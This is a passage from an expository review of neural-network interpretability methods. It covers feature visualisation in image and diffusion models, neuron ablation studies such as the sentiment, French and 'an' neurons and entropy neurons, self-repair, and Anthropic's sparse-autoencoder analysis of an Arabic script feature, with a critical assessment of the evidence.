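The experiment does not support so strong a conclusion about individual interpretations. It is good evidence that an optimised image for a class does not show the steps by which the network recognises that class in a photograph. But the image can still show something that activates a neuron, even if it does so through an unusual path through the network. Geirhos and colleagues also tested only neurons in the last layer. The curve and high-low frequency detectors are in early layers, and other researchers had checked those with photographs, drawn stimuli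 and weights. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to suggest hypotheses, not to confirm them. They also suggest combining it with dataset examples, but warn that someone with access to a network can manipulate those too.

Suppose optimisation works perfectly and a researcher knows the inputs with the highest and lowest activations, and both activation values. The activation for any other input must lie between the two values, so guessing the midpoint is wrong by at most half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, no method of using this information can guarantee a smaller error.

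Two neurons can have the same lowest and highest activations, at the same inputs, and still respond very differently in between. Suppose each neuron takes a single number between 0 and 1 as input, and its activation is 0 at input 0 and 1 at input 1. The first stays near 0 until the input reaches 0.9 and then rises steeply. The second rises steeply at the start and stays near 1 from 0.1 onwards. At an input of 0.5, the first neuron's activation is near 0 and the second's is near 1.

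Knowing that activations only ever rise with the input would not help, because both neurons already meet this condition. The proof also covers several other restrictions, including networks trained in the usual way. The researcher can make better predictions by knowing that the activation changes slowly with the input, or that it is linear in a single variable. The theorem covers worst-case guarantees, not how often optimised images mislead in practice. It also assumes that the researcher has no other evidence, which is a reason to sample the rest of the activation range.

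### Visualising features in a diffusion model

Szokalski and Modrzejewski extended feature visualisation to Stable Diffusion 1.5, which generates an image by starting from noise and removing it in many steps. The model works on a compressed version of the image, called a latent. A feature may be active only at some steps, so the researchers first found the steps at which it was most often among the 20 strongest features. They then optimised a latent to activate the feature at one of those steps and converted the result into an image. Two additional penalties kept the latent's values in the range the model can convert properly.

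Optimisation from noise failed, so for both neurons and SAE features the researchers started from an image that the model had generated while they steered the feature. Optimising one neuron produced mixtures of eyes, noses, paws and fur, while optimising SAE feature 10331 produced recognisable human figures at two of the three steps they examined. The dataset examples for feature 10331 also contained people. Steering this feature gave mostly plain grey-blue images, so the human figures probably came from the optimisation rather than the starting image.

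The top dataset examples for SAE feature 9984 had no object or texture in common, but its optimised images showed strokes running from the top left to the bottom right. The dataset examples shared that diagonal composition, which would have been easy to miss without the optimised images.

This is a good example of feature visualisation suggesting a hypothesis, but the study didn't measure whether the images help people predict anything. The researchers chose the settings by eye and present selected results. The optimised image for feature 9984 reached an activation of 10.6, while the highest they observed in normal operation was 3 to 4. Optimisation had again taken the feature well outside its normal range, which is where the manipulated ResNet-50 behaved differently.

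### Changing a feature and reconstructing the image

Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, start with a real photograph and change one feature in it. Their aim is to separate features that are active in the same places, such as one for the presence of a pattern and one for its density. They trained SAEs on two vision transformers, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2. If h is the list of activations for one patch of the image, z is the activation of the chosen feature and **d** is its direction, the edited patch is

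h′ = h + (γ − 1)z**d**

A γ of 1 leaves the patch unchanged, 0 removes the feature's contribution, and 2 doubles it. The method adds only this difference to the original activations, which avoids introducing the SAE's other reconstruction errors. It edits the smallest group of patches that contains at least 80% of the feature's total activation, with a minimum of four patches. A separate network then turns the edited activations back into an image.

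One feature's top examples suggested that it represented pale tail feathers, but it could also have represented the tail's pose or a bird in flight. When the researchers increased the feature's activation, the tail became whiter, which supported the pale-feather interpretation.

They tested the method on 1,000 features for each combination of network and image collection. For each feature, they chose five pairs of photographs that the network represented similarly but that differed greatly in the feature's activation. An OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-Terra, had to choose the photograph in each pair with the higher activation. The table shows the results for DINOv3 on a collection of North American bird photographs and on ImageNet.

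| Evidence given to the AI judge | Birds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8% | 74.1% |
| Strongly activating examples | 66.3% | 74.7% |
| Strong examples and reconstructions | 68.2% | 71.4% |
| Strong and weak examples | 73.0% | 76.9% |
| Strong and weak examples and reconstructions | 74.8% | 76.2% |

Adding reconstructions to the strong and weak examples improved accuracy in seven of the eight combinations, but only by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points. Adding weak examples to strong ones helped more in every case, by 1.7 to 6.9 points, although some of that gain may come from the process of elimination. Because the judge was an AI model, the results do not show that people understand the features better.

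The reconstructions can also be wrong. Gu and colleagues checked whether each edit changed the feature's measured activation in the intended direction. It did so only 64.4% of the time for features of individual patches, and 87.0% of the time for features of the token that summarises the whole image. They changed the whole-image features indirectly, by combining several patch features. A visible change in the reconstruction therefore only suggests what a single patch feature means, and that interpretation still needs testing on unedited photographs.

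## Removing single neurons: sentiment, French and the word "an"

Most of the experiments so far concern what activates a feature, while ablation tests whether the network uses it. A neuron always passes some number to later layers, so removing it means replacing its activation with another value, and the choice of value can change the result.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Zero ablation sets the neuron's activation to zero on every input. Mean ablation replaces it with the neuron's average over a reference dataset, so later layers still receive a typical contribution that doesn't depend on the input. Resample ablation uses the neuron's activation on another input, picked at random, so later layers receive a realistic value from the wrong text or image.

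An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Neuron A has an activation of 10 on 10% of tokens and 0 on the rest, so its mean is 1. Neuron B has an activation of 4 on half the tokens and 6 on the other half, so its mean is 5.

| Ablation | Change to neuron A | Change to neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | By 10 on 10% of tokens | By 4 or 6 on every token |
| Mean | By 9 on 10% of tokens, by 1 on the rest | By 1 on every token |
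| Resample | By 10 on 18% of tokens | By 2 on half the tokens |

Zero is a normal value for A, but B never reaches it. Setting B to zero could therefore do a lot of damage unrelated to the difference between 4 and 6, the only information B carries. Mean ablation suits B better, but it sets A to 1, a value A never takes. Resampling keeps each value realistic but can produce unusual combinations. If A responds to French, for example, resampling will sometimes make it active in an English sentence, and some of the damage will come from this false signal.

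Morcos and colleagues warned that fixing a neuron at a very unlikely value would probably harm performance drastically. They compared zero and mean ablation in networks trained on small colour photographs, removing more and more neurons, and found that mean ablation did significantly more damage. This may be because many neurons in these networks resemble A, so setting a large number of them to their averages at once would produce a state that no photograph produces. Researchers also have to choose between zero and mean ablation when they ablate a feature of a sparse autoencoder.

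### The sentiment neuron

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever reported the best-known early example of an interpretable neuron in a language model in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017). They trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units on more than 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network reads a review one byte (roughly one character) at a time. After each byte, it updates its units, whose values act as a running summary of the text, and predicts the next byte.

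To find out what the summary contained, Radford and colleagues recorded the units' values at the end of each review and trained a linear classifier to separate positive reviews from negative ones. One unit stood out in the classifier's weights. On film reviews from IMDB, its final values formed two distinct groups, one for each sentiment. A threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30% of test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier using all 4,096 units. They took this to suggest that the network stored almost all its information about sentiment in that unit.

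The researchers also steered the network by fixing the unit at +1 or −1 while it wrote new reviews. The samples they published mostly had the matching sentiment, although some negative ones included positive sentences, possibly because the training data contained more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. The experiment shows that the unit can influence the output. However, the researchers didn't measure how often the sentiment matched, and the unit's value normally varies during a review.

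Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested the stronger claim about where the information is. Using the published network, they trained the classifier on all the units, on the sentiment unit alone, and on all the units except that one. The table shows accuracy on four sets of reviews.

| Units available to the classifier | Stanford film reviews | Rotten Tomatoes | Amazon | IMDB |
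|---|---|---|---|---|
| All units | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| Sentiment unit only | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |

Without the sentiment unit, accuracy fell by at most 0.66 percentage points, and on the Stanford reviews it rose slightly. The researchers then trained 1,000 classifiers on the Stanford reviews, each using 100 randomly chosen units. Most of them did better than the sentiment unit alone. Only about 2.4% of the random sets would include the sentiment unit, so its presence can't explain why most of the classifiers did better.

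A unit is sufficient for a prediction if it allows the prediction on its own, and necessary if the prediction fails without it. Suppose two units always have the same value and each predicts sentiment with 92% accuracy. Each is sufficient for that accuracy, but neither is necessary, because the other remains when one is removed. Units can also be necessary without being sufficient. If a review is positive exactly when two random on/off units differ, the two units together predict sentiment perfectly, but either one alone does no better than chance.

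Radford and colleagues' comparison showed that the single unit was nearly sufficient to classify sentiment. The other units could still have carried the same information, because repeating it would add little to the score. The results with 100 random units are good evidence that much of the information is also in other units. The sentiment unit is still unusual, since it takes about 100 random units to match it.

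Donnelly and Roegiest call their experiment an ablation, but they removed the unit from the classifier's inputs, not from the language model. The retrained classifier could also find the same information in other units. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether the language model uses the unit to predict the next byte. Each unit in a recurrent network can also affect the others at the next step, so by the end of a review, some of the sentiment information in the remaining units may have come from the deleted one. A more direct test would fix the unit at its average value while the language model runs and measure how much worse the model's predictions become.

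The final values can also be distorted by words added to the end of a review. When Donnelly and Roegiest added the word "Wonderful" to the end of each Stanford review, the accuracy of the classifier that used all the units fell from 91.76% to 52.17%. Accuracy on the much longer IMDB reviews barely changed with one extra word but fell to 50.30% with ten. Averaging the units' values over the whole review largely prevented these drops. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* also reports poorer results on long documents and on text that differs from reviews.

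In later language models, many neurons seem to contribute to a direction that represents sentiment. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) found that a single direction mostly captured sentiment in a range of models, and that intervening on it changed their output. In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, the output weights of a few neurons align closely with this direction. One of these neurons seems to respond to words such as "however" when they follow something negative, and another to negative words after a contraction of "not". The researchers describe these examples as anecdotal, but if the interpretations are correct, removing any one of these neurons would affect only some of the ways the model computes sentiment.

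### The French neuron

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) started from a list of properties and searched for neurons that matched them in seven models from the Pythia family, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Their method, sparse probing, trains a linear classifier to detect a property, such as French text, from the activations of at most *k* neurons. When *k* is 1, the method searches for the single neuron that best detects the property.

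They scored each classifier with F1, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR ⁄ (P + R)

The invented feature from the first section, with 80% precision and 60% recall, would have an F1 of about 69%. Precision and recall are also useful separately. High recall with low precision suggests that a neuron responds to something broader than the label, or to several things. High precision with low recall suggests that it responds to something narrower. For example, one neuron found in a search for verbs responded to most verbs but not to passive ones.

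To find neurons for particular languages, the team averaged each neuron's activation over whole passages from the proceedings of the European Parliament. This average could not distinguish a neuron for French from one for French nouns, so they also recorded the activation on every token. The best French neuron was active on French text in general and almost inactive on other languages. Similar neurons responded to particular programming languages. One was active on the word "return" in Go code but not in other languages that also use it, which suggests that such neurons help distinguish between uses of a shared token.

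The team then zero-ablated the French neuron and measured the loss, which is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. In the smallest model, with about 12,000 neurons, the loss on French passages rose by 8% on average, while other text was nearly unaffected. If the loss on French started at 3, an 8% rise would add 0.24 and lower the typical probability of the correct token by about 21%. In the largest model, with about 524,000 neurons, removing one neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%, which would lower that probability by about 0.6% from the same starting point.

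The 8% rise is strong evidence that the small model uses the neuron on French text. The lack of harm on other text adds less than it seems to, because the neuron is already close to zero there and setting it to zero changes almost nothing. This result mainly confirms when the neuron is active, which the team had already measured. Mean ablation would have been a different test, because it would have made the neuron slightly active on English text too.

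Gurnee and colleagues think the neuron is probably monosemantic but stress how hard this is to prove. The neuron also responds to French names and other words closely associated with France in text that isn't French. Whether these count as exceptions depends on what we mean by "French". As with the curve detectors, the researchers could also have missed a rare second stimulus.

A high F1 score can be misleading. Another neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. Most of the rest were section headings, which hardly affected the score because they are rare in random text. Neurons that seemed to detect compound words such as "social security" did worse. They distinguished the compound almost perfectly from its two words used apart, but on a wider range of text they responded to a huge variety of unrelated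 phrases.

Neurons that depend on the surrounding text also occur in other models. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) found some in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, including one that distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. The researchers identified them from the model's weights and one representative text, and the neurons did not need to be active on that text. This method did not require collecting activations over a large body of text.

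### Average accuracy and individual classes

An average would easily hide the effect of removing the French neuron. If French made up 1% of the test data and had a typical loss, an 8% rise on French would raise the overall loss by about 0.08%. This problem is central to the exchange between Morcos and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues. Morcos and colleagues found that selective neurons were no more important than others to an image network's overall performance, while Zhou and colleagues found large effects on particular classes.

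Zhou and colleagues removed each neuron in the last convolutional layer of the bed neuron's network, one at a time. Each removal lowered overall accuracy by less than one percentage point, but more than half lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. Removing a neuron that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. That loss lowers overall accuracy by only 0.14 points because the network has 365 equally common classes.

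Zhou and colleagues checked whether these numbers came simply from picking the worst of so many classes. They rotated the layer's activation space at random and removed the resulting directions one at a time. This damaged the worst-affected class less than removing single neurons did, so selection alone doesn't explain the effect. They also removed several neurons together, starting with those whose removal harmed a given class most. Removing five neurons lowered accuracy on that class by about 28%, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40%, while removing randomly chosen neurons had a negligible effect.

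A further test checked whether a neuron's interpretation predicts the effect of removing it. A classifier used the overlap between each neuron's activations and labelled concepts to predict which class its removal would harm most. The classifier was trained on data from three copies of the network and was right for 38.67% of the neurons in two other copies. Picking a class at random would be expected to be right 0.3% of the time. Always guessing the most common answer might do better than that, but probably not nearly as well as the classifier.

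Zhou and colleagues point out that the two sets of results are compatible, because one concerns a neuron's average importance across classes and the other its importance for particular classes. The negative correlation that Morcos and colleagues reported came mostly from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. If a neuron is interpreted as responding to waterfalls, removing it should make the network worse at recognizing waterfalls, and a test that averages over every class is unlikely to detect that.

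Removing units can raise accuracy on some classes as well as lower it on others. Zhou and colleagues found that accuracy on some classes rose slightly when they removed a neuron, and they saw no meaningful connection between those classes and the neuron. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) also reports improvements on some classes after removing 10% or 25% of the units in a layer of VGG-19, another image classifier.

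The effect of removing a neuron also depends on how the network was trained. When Zhou and colleagues trained with dropout, which silences a random half of the layer's neurons at each training step, removing one neuron did much less damage to the class it affected most, because the network had spread the information over more neurons. A small effect in an ablation experiment may therefore mean that the network learned to work with neurons missing, even if each neuron still contributes to the answer.

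### The "an" neuron

Researchers can also work backwards from the output. Miller and Neo (2023), in *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2*, studied how GPT-2 Large chooses between "a" and "an". The choice depends on the following word, which the model has not yet produced. They wrote a prompt about picking a pear from a pear tree and then something from an apple tree. The model gave "an" a probability of 64% as the next token. When they replaced "apple" with "lemon", "a" became more likely than "an".

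They then used activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another. They ran the lemon prompt but gave one part of the model the activation it had on the apple prompt. If D is the score of "an" minus the score of "a", the share of the difference that the patch restores is

recovery = (D_patched − D_lemon) ⁄ (D_apple − D_lemon)

Suppose D is 1 on the apple prompt and −1 on the lemon prompt. A patch that raises D from −1 to 0 has a recovery of 50%. Patching only neuron 892 in layer 31 gave a recovery of 50%, and patching all the neurons in the layer together gave 49%, so patching the other neurons as well did not increase recovery on this pair of prompts.

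Unlike ablation, patching starts with the wrong answer and tests how far one neuron can restore the right one. A neuron could pass this test and still be unnecessary if other parts of the model can do the same job. Miller and Neo reported no ablation of the neuron, so they showed that it can produce about half of the shift toward the right answer on one pair of prompts, but not that it is necessary.

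A single pair of prompts is a narrow basis for an interpretation, so they also ran the model on about 10 million tokens of varied text. The higher the neuron's activation, the more often "an" was the model's top prediction, and at the highest activations it always was. This is partly because the neuron's output weights match the model's representation of "an" more closely than any other neuron's do, so a high activation directly raises the score of "an". The neuron also raises the scores of related tokens such as "An".

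The relationship was noisy at lower activations, possibly because other neurons also promote "an". The model was poor at predicting "an", making it the top prediction only about 1,500 times although the word occurred about 12,000 times.

The neuron's output weights alone would not have been enough to identify its role. Miller and Neo searched for other neurons whose output weights matched a particular token much better than any other neuron's weights did. One seemed to predict "though", but it also promoted "however", so its activation did not reliably indicate whether the model would predict "though". They got cleaner results by also requiring that the neuron match its token much better than it matched any other token.

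The interpretation covers how the neuron affects the output but not how the model determines that "an" is needed. In patching experiments, attention in layer 26 appeared to bring in information about the apple, but no single layer stood out as the cause of the neuron's activation. In the discussion under their post, the researchers suggested that the neuron partly amplifies the model's existing preference for "an", because its input weights also match "an". The neuron is therefore better described as promoting the token "an" than as detecting that the next word starts with a vowel.

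### Neurons that change the model's confidence

Some neurons have a large effect that is hard to see from their logit weights. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies entropy neurons, which other researchers had already noticed in the last layer of GPT-2. These neurons have large output weights but almost no direct effect on which token the model favours. Training penalises large weights, so it would probably have shrunk these weights if the neurons were useless.

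The explanation depends on layer normalisation. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, **x**. Before the model turns the final total into token scores, it subtracts the average of the numbers in **x** and divides by their standard deviation. An entropy neuron adds to **x** along directions that have almost no effect on the scores. In GPT-2 Small, where **x** has 768 dimensions, there are roughly a dozen such directions. Adding to **x** along them still increases the standard deviation, so everything else in **x** becomes smaller after the division.

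Suppose three tokens have scores of 4, 2 and 0, which give them probabilities of about 87%, 12% and 2%. If an entropy neuron doubles the standard deviation, the scores become 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities become about 67%, 24% and 9%. The order is the same, but the model is less confident.

Stolfo and colleagues tested this account with mean ablation. If nᵢ is the neuron's activation, n̄ᵢ its average and **w**ᵢ its output weights, the ablated total is

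**x**′ = **x** + (n̄ᵢ − nᵢ)**w**ᵢ

They measured the average size of the change in loss in two ways. The total effect lets the standard deviation change along with **x**, while the direct effect holds it at its original value. If the account is right, the two effects should differ much more for entropy neurons than for other neurons.

On 25,600 tokens of web text, the total and direct effects of 100 randomly chosen neurons did not differ significantly. For six entropy neurons the difference was substantial, and for some the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total. This is good evidence for the proposed mechanism because the two measurements differ only in the step it depends on. The team found similar neurons in several other model families, including Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2.

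A test that counted correct predictions would miss entropy neurons almost entirely, since removing one rarely changes the top token. Lower confidence increases the loss when the model's top prediction is correct and reduces it when the prediction is wrong. In text that repeats an earlier passage, where the model tends to copy what followed the first time, these neurons lowered its confidence. Stolfo and colleagues interpret this as a hedge against being confidently wrong.

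### When later layers compensate

Later parts of a network may duplicate what an ablation removes. They may also change their behaviour after the ablation and make up for some of the loss, which is called self-repair.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) traced part of this effect to individual neurons in Pythia-160M. The researchers resample-ablated an attention head just before the last layer of neurons. On many tokens, the neuron that compensated most had been suppressing the correct token before the ablation and suppressed it less afterward.

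Suppose, with invented numbers, that the head adds 3 to the score of the correct token, a later neuron subtracts 1, and the rest of the model contributes 5, for a total of 7. If ablating the head removes its contribution and the neuron then subtracts only 0.2, the total is 4.8. The score has fallen by 2.2, which underestimates the head's original contribution of 3 by about a quarter.

Normalisation can have a similar effect. Removing a large contribution usually lowers the standard deviation used in the division, so the remaining contributions become slightly larger. Researchers can separate direct effects from compensation by holding later components at the values they had before the ablation. Gandelsman and colleagues did something similar in CLIP. For entropy neurons, however, holding the normalisation fixed removes the effect that matters, so researchers need to measure both with it fixed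 and with it free to change.

Removing the French neuron from the largest Pythia model raised loss by only 0.2%, possibly because later layers compensated. The model may instead contain several neurons for French, or narrower ones for particular kinds of French text. Gurnee and colleagues think this can happen when larger models split a broad feature into finer ones. Holding later layers fixed while removing the neuron would test the first explanation, and removing the French neurons together would test the second.

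## The Arabic script feature in a one-layer language model

The search for the French neuron could only find individual neurons, so it would miss a language that a model spreads over many of them. Bricken and colleagues, a team at the AI company Anthropic, instead trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on a small language model and examined a few of the resulting features in detail. The feature they describe most fully, number 3450, responds to text in Arabic script, which is used to write Arabic, Farsi and Urdu.

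"Towards Monosemanticity" argues for five claims about the Arabic script feature. When the feature is active, the text is usually in Arabic script (specificity), and when the text is in Arabic script, the feature is usually active (sensitivity). The feature's effect on the model's output fits this interpretation. No single neuron does the same job, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on a different model finds a similar feature (universality). The last two claims concern the method as much as the label. If a single neuron matched the feature, the Arabic label would still be correct, but the SAE would have added nothing.

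### The model and the autoencoder

The model is a transformer with one attention layer and one layer of 512 neurons. The team trained it on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of text, and then trained SAEs on the neurons' activations for 8 billion tokens. The SAE they studied most closely has 4,096 features. It computes

**f** = ReLU(W_e(**x** − **b**_d) + **b**_e)

**x̂** = W_d**f** + **b**_d

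Here **x** is the list of 512 neuron activations, **f** is the list of 4,096 feature activations, and **x̂** is the SAE's reconstruction of **x**. The first equation is the encoder and the second is the decoder. Each row of W_e determines which neuron activations set off one feature, and each column of W_d is that feature's direction, scaled to length 1. The lists **b**_d and **b**_e are constants that training sets. Training minimises the average of

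‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

where λ sets the penalty on feature activations.

A feature therefore has one list of 512 numbers for detecting it and another for its direction, and the two can differ. Neel Nanda, who replicated the study on another one-layer model, found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between them (1 means they point the same way, and 0 means they are perpendicular). Bricken and colleagues suggest that the lists can differ because, when several features have similar directions, detection weights that are further apart help prevent one feature from activating the others.

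The single layer makes the feature's effects easier to study. Only two weight matrices and a normalisation step separate the neurons from the token scores, so a feature's effect on the scores is nearly linear. The model also has no later layers that could compensate for an ablation.

### A computational proxy

To measure specificity and sensitivity, the team needed to know which of many millions of tokens were in Arabic script. They used a computational proxy, a score that a program can calculate for any piece of text *s*:

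score(s) = log(P(s | Arabic script) ⁄ P(s))

The score is positive if *s* is more likely in Arabic script than in the dataset as a whole. By Bayes' rule, the ratio of these two probabilities equals P(Arabic script | s) ⁄ P(Arabic script), which is easy to estimate because Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, puts Arabic characters in separate blocks. The team set P(Arabic script | s) to 1 if every character in *s* comes from those blocks and to 10⁻¹⁰ otherwise. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, so a purely Arabic string scores ln(1 ⁄ 0.0013), or about 6.6, and a string with at least one non-Arabic character scores about −16.4. A feature may also respond to earlier tokens, so the program took the highest score among the strings that end at the current token.

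The proxy wrongly treats spaces and punctuation as non-Arabic, even in the middle of an Arabic sentence. The tokeniser, which divides text into tokens, also splits many Arabic characters into two fragments, which other scripts may share. The team estimated the probability for a lone fragment from how often it occurs in Arabic text. A fragment that belonged to Arabic only 1% of the time would still score about 2, so a cut-off at zero is lenient.

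Few concepts have boundaries as clear as a script's. Bricken and colleagues note that a proxy would be difficult to define for text about fantasy games, for example. They acknowledge that they cherry-picked features that were easy to analyse for their detailed studies. The results can therefore show that an SAE finds some features that pass demanding tests, but not that a typical feature would pass them. The team assessed typical features separately, with human and automated scores.

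### Specificity and sensitivity

Of the tokens on which feature 3450 is active, 81% are in Arabic script. Since Arabic makes up 0.13% of all tokens, this is an enrichment of about 620 times. The share depends heavily on the strength of the activation:

| Activation | Share in Arabic script | Enrichment |
|---|---|---|
| Barely active | 25% | About 190 times |
| Any activation | 81% | About 620 times |
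| Above 5 | 98% | About 750 times |

The highest possible enrichment is about 770 times, when every token is Arabic. Even the weakest activations are far from random, but using them to find Arabic text would give a wrong result three times out of four. The 81% applies only to text with this much Arabic and would be lower if Arabic were rarer.

Some of the remaining 19% may be spaces and punctuation in Arabic text. The feature's direction may also be at a small angle to the ideal one, which Bricken and colleagues point out could make it behave inconsistently at low activations. When they weighted each activation by its size, as the curve detector team had done, most of the total came from Arabic script.

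Feature 3450 also misses some Arabic tokens in systematic ways. In a random sample, it was inactive on five instances of "al-", the prefix that corresponds to "the". Another Arabic feature, 3134, was active in exactly those places. When the tokeniser splits a character in two, feature 3450 usually responds only to the last fragment, while feature 3399 responds to the first. Researchers later used the term "absorption" for a related pattern, in which a narrow feature takes over some of the instances that a broader one should cover. Detecting all Arabic text would require combining several features.

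The team summarised specificity and sensitivity with one number, a correlation of 0.74 between the feature's activation and the proxy over about 40 million tokens. This number is hard to convert into the share of Arabic tokens the feature misses, because it also depends on how much the activations vary. A feature could be active on every Arabic token and no others, but have exponentially distributed activations, with many weak values and few strong ones. Its correlation with a yes-or-no label would then be only about 0.71. A correlation of 0.74 is good evidence of a close connection, but it is not an estimate of sensitivity.

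### Effects on the output

Bricken and colleagues first estimated the feature's effect from the weights. The logit weights for a feature with direction **d** are

**v** = **d** W_down π L W_unembed

Here W_down carries the neurons' activations back into the model's running total, π and L approximate the normalisation step, and W_unembed converts the total into a score for each possible next token. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the team shifted the weights to make their median zero. Most tokens had weights near zero, but a small, separate group made up of Arabic characters and fragments that help form them had much higher weights.

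Logit weights can overstate a feature's importance. The effects may be too small to matter, other features may already have made the favoured tokens very unlikely, or the approximation of the normalisation step may be poor. To check, the team ablated the feature by replacing **x** with **x** − f**d** on every token of a passage, where f is the feature's activation. Like the image edits of Gu and colleagues, this avoids the SAE's reconstruction errors. Those errors are considerable, since replacing the activations with the SAE's output does about 21% as much damage as setting all 512 neurons to zero.

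In the published examples, removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic tokens, and the effect was larger where the feature had been more active. The only tokens that became more likely were punctuation marks that Arabic shares with other scripts. These are examples, not an average over a dataset, so we cannot compare them with the 8% rise in loss from removing the French neuron.

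The team also steered the model by giving it the numbers from 1 to 10 as a prompt, fixing the feature at the highest activation they had observed, and letting the model continue. They report that text generated with a feature pinned this way matches the feature's interpretation. In real text, the Arabic feature reaches such an activation in Arabic passages but probably never after a list of numbers, so the experiment tests what the feature can do more than what it normally does.

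The output is independent evidence because the SAE was trained only on the neurons' activations. If the SAE had only picked up a regularity in the text, there would be no particular reason to expect the feature's direction to favour Arabic tokens. However, the evidence supports the label more strongly than the exact direction. Neurons active on Arabic text probably tend to promote Arabic tokens, so a neighbouring direction might have passed the same tests.

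### Comparison with single neurons

To check whether the SAE had copied a neuron that already responded to Arabic, Bricken and colleagues looked for neurons with Arabic script among the 20 examples that activated them most strongly. They found only one such neuron. One of its examples was in Arabic script, 18 were in English and one was in Cyrillic.

The Arabic feature's direction has 27 coefficients of at least 0.1 in absolute size, whereas a direction that matched a single neuron would have one coefficient near 1 or −1 and 511 near zero. The three largest coefficients by absolute size are negative, so the direction involves lowering those neurons' activations.

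This is still not conclusive, because many contributions could cancel out and leave a feature that behaves like one neuron, so the team compared activations directly. Neuron 489, whose activations correlated most with the feature's, responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic makes up only a small part of its examples. This arrangement makes sense under superposition, since a passage is rarely in two languages at once, so they seldom interfere.

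In Nanda's replication, about 4% of features had directions that could be described well with a single neuron. Another 4% needed two to ten neurons, and the remaining 92% needed more than ten. The Arabic feature does not seem unusual in this respect.

### DNA, base64 and Hebrew

The team ran the same tests on three other features. One responds to DNA sequences, written as strings of A, T, C and G. Another responds to base64, a way of writing binary data with letters, digits and two symbols. The third responds to Hebrew script.

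| Feature | Correlation with proxy | What the most similar neuron responds to | Correlation with match in second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 0.74 | A mixture of non-English languages | 0.91 |
| DNA | 0.80 | Mostly things other than DNA | 0.92 |
| Base64 | 0.38 | Base64, code, HTML labels and parts of URLs | 0.85 |
| Hebrew | 0.55 | A mixture of non-English languages | 0.92 |

The proxy for Hebrew uses Unicode blocks, like the one for Arabic. For DNA and base64, the program calculates the probability of producing the string by picking each character at random from the relevant alphabet, then divides it by the product of the tokens' ordinary frequencies. This can misclassify ordinary words. For example, "CAT" has a probability of 1 in 64 as random DNA. If it made up one in 100,000 tokens, the ratio would be about 1,560, and the proxy would classify the English word as DNA. The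 team avoided this by always scoring at least two tokens together.

Bricken and colleagues attribute the base64 feature's low correlation of 0.38 mostly to the proxy, which they think is too broad, rather than to the feature being a poor detector. Hexadecimal strings, which contain only digits and the letters A to F, also fit the base64 alphabet and look nothing like ordinary text, so the proxy gives them high scores. In the model, a different feature responds to them. Repeating the comparison with a proxy that excludes hexadecimal would test this explanation.

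The base64 feature also has two related features. An SAE with only 512 features has a single feature for all base64 text, which splits into three in an SAE with 4,096. One of the three responds mainly to letters and another to digits. The digit feature predicts that the next token will not be a digit, which is correct because the tokeniser would have merged two neighbouring digits into one token. The third feature seemed to follow no rule until the team noticed that it responded strongly to a token that encodes six spaces. They then decoded its strongest examples and found ordinary text. None of the strongest examples for the other two features contained any. Without decoding the strings, a researcher might have called the third feature uninterpretable.

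The DNA proxy, by contrast, is too narrow. It misses a sequence if a space separates two groups of letters. The team inspected random examples where the proxy and the feature disagreed, and in all but two the feature correctly indicated DNA. It even responded to the notation that introduces a sequence, before any letters appeared, and ablating the feature made the model worse at predicting the letters that followed.

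For Hebrew, both explanations seem to apply. The proxy excludes spaces and punctuation in Hebrew text, and another feature covers the fragment that begins most Hebrew characters. The Hebrew feature also responds weakly to other scripts, which neither explanation accounts for.

The correlation alone doesn't show whether the feature or the proxy is bad. As with the hand-labelled curves, the researchers trusted the network over their labels when the two conflicted, which could let a wrong interpretation go unnoticed. The DNA examples are more convincing than the faint curves because a reader can check whether a string is DNA without relying on the network.

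### A similar feature in a second model

The team trained a second transformer on the same data, starting from different random weights, and trained an SAE on it. The neurons of the two models do not correspond, so comparing feature directions would be meaningless. The team instead searched the second SAE for the feature whose activations correlated most with those of feature 3450 on the same 40,960,000 tokens. The best match had a correlation of 0.91 and also responded to Arabic script, with fewer unrelated responses at low activations than feature 3450.

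The logit weights of the two features had a correlation of only 0.23. Both features gave high weights to Arabic tokens, but most of the vocabulary is not Arabic, and their small weights on those other tokens were mostly unrelated. The team attributes these small weights to interference from superposition. An extreme case is a pair of features that respond to abbreviations of the journal name *PLOS ONE* in citations. Their activations had a correlation of 0.98, but their logit weights were negatively correlated. Both strongly promoted only one token, the full stop that follows the abbreviation.

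To compare how features affected predictions in practice, Bricken and colleagues multiplied a feature's activation on each token by the feature's logit weight for the token that came next. Features with similar activations in the two models usually had similar values on this measure too, which suggests that they helped predict the same tokens.

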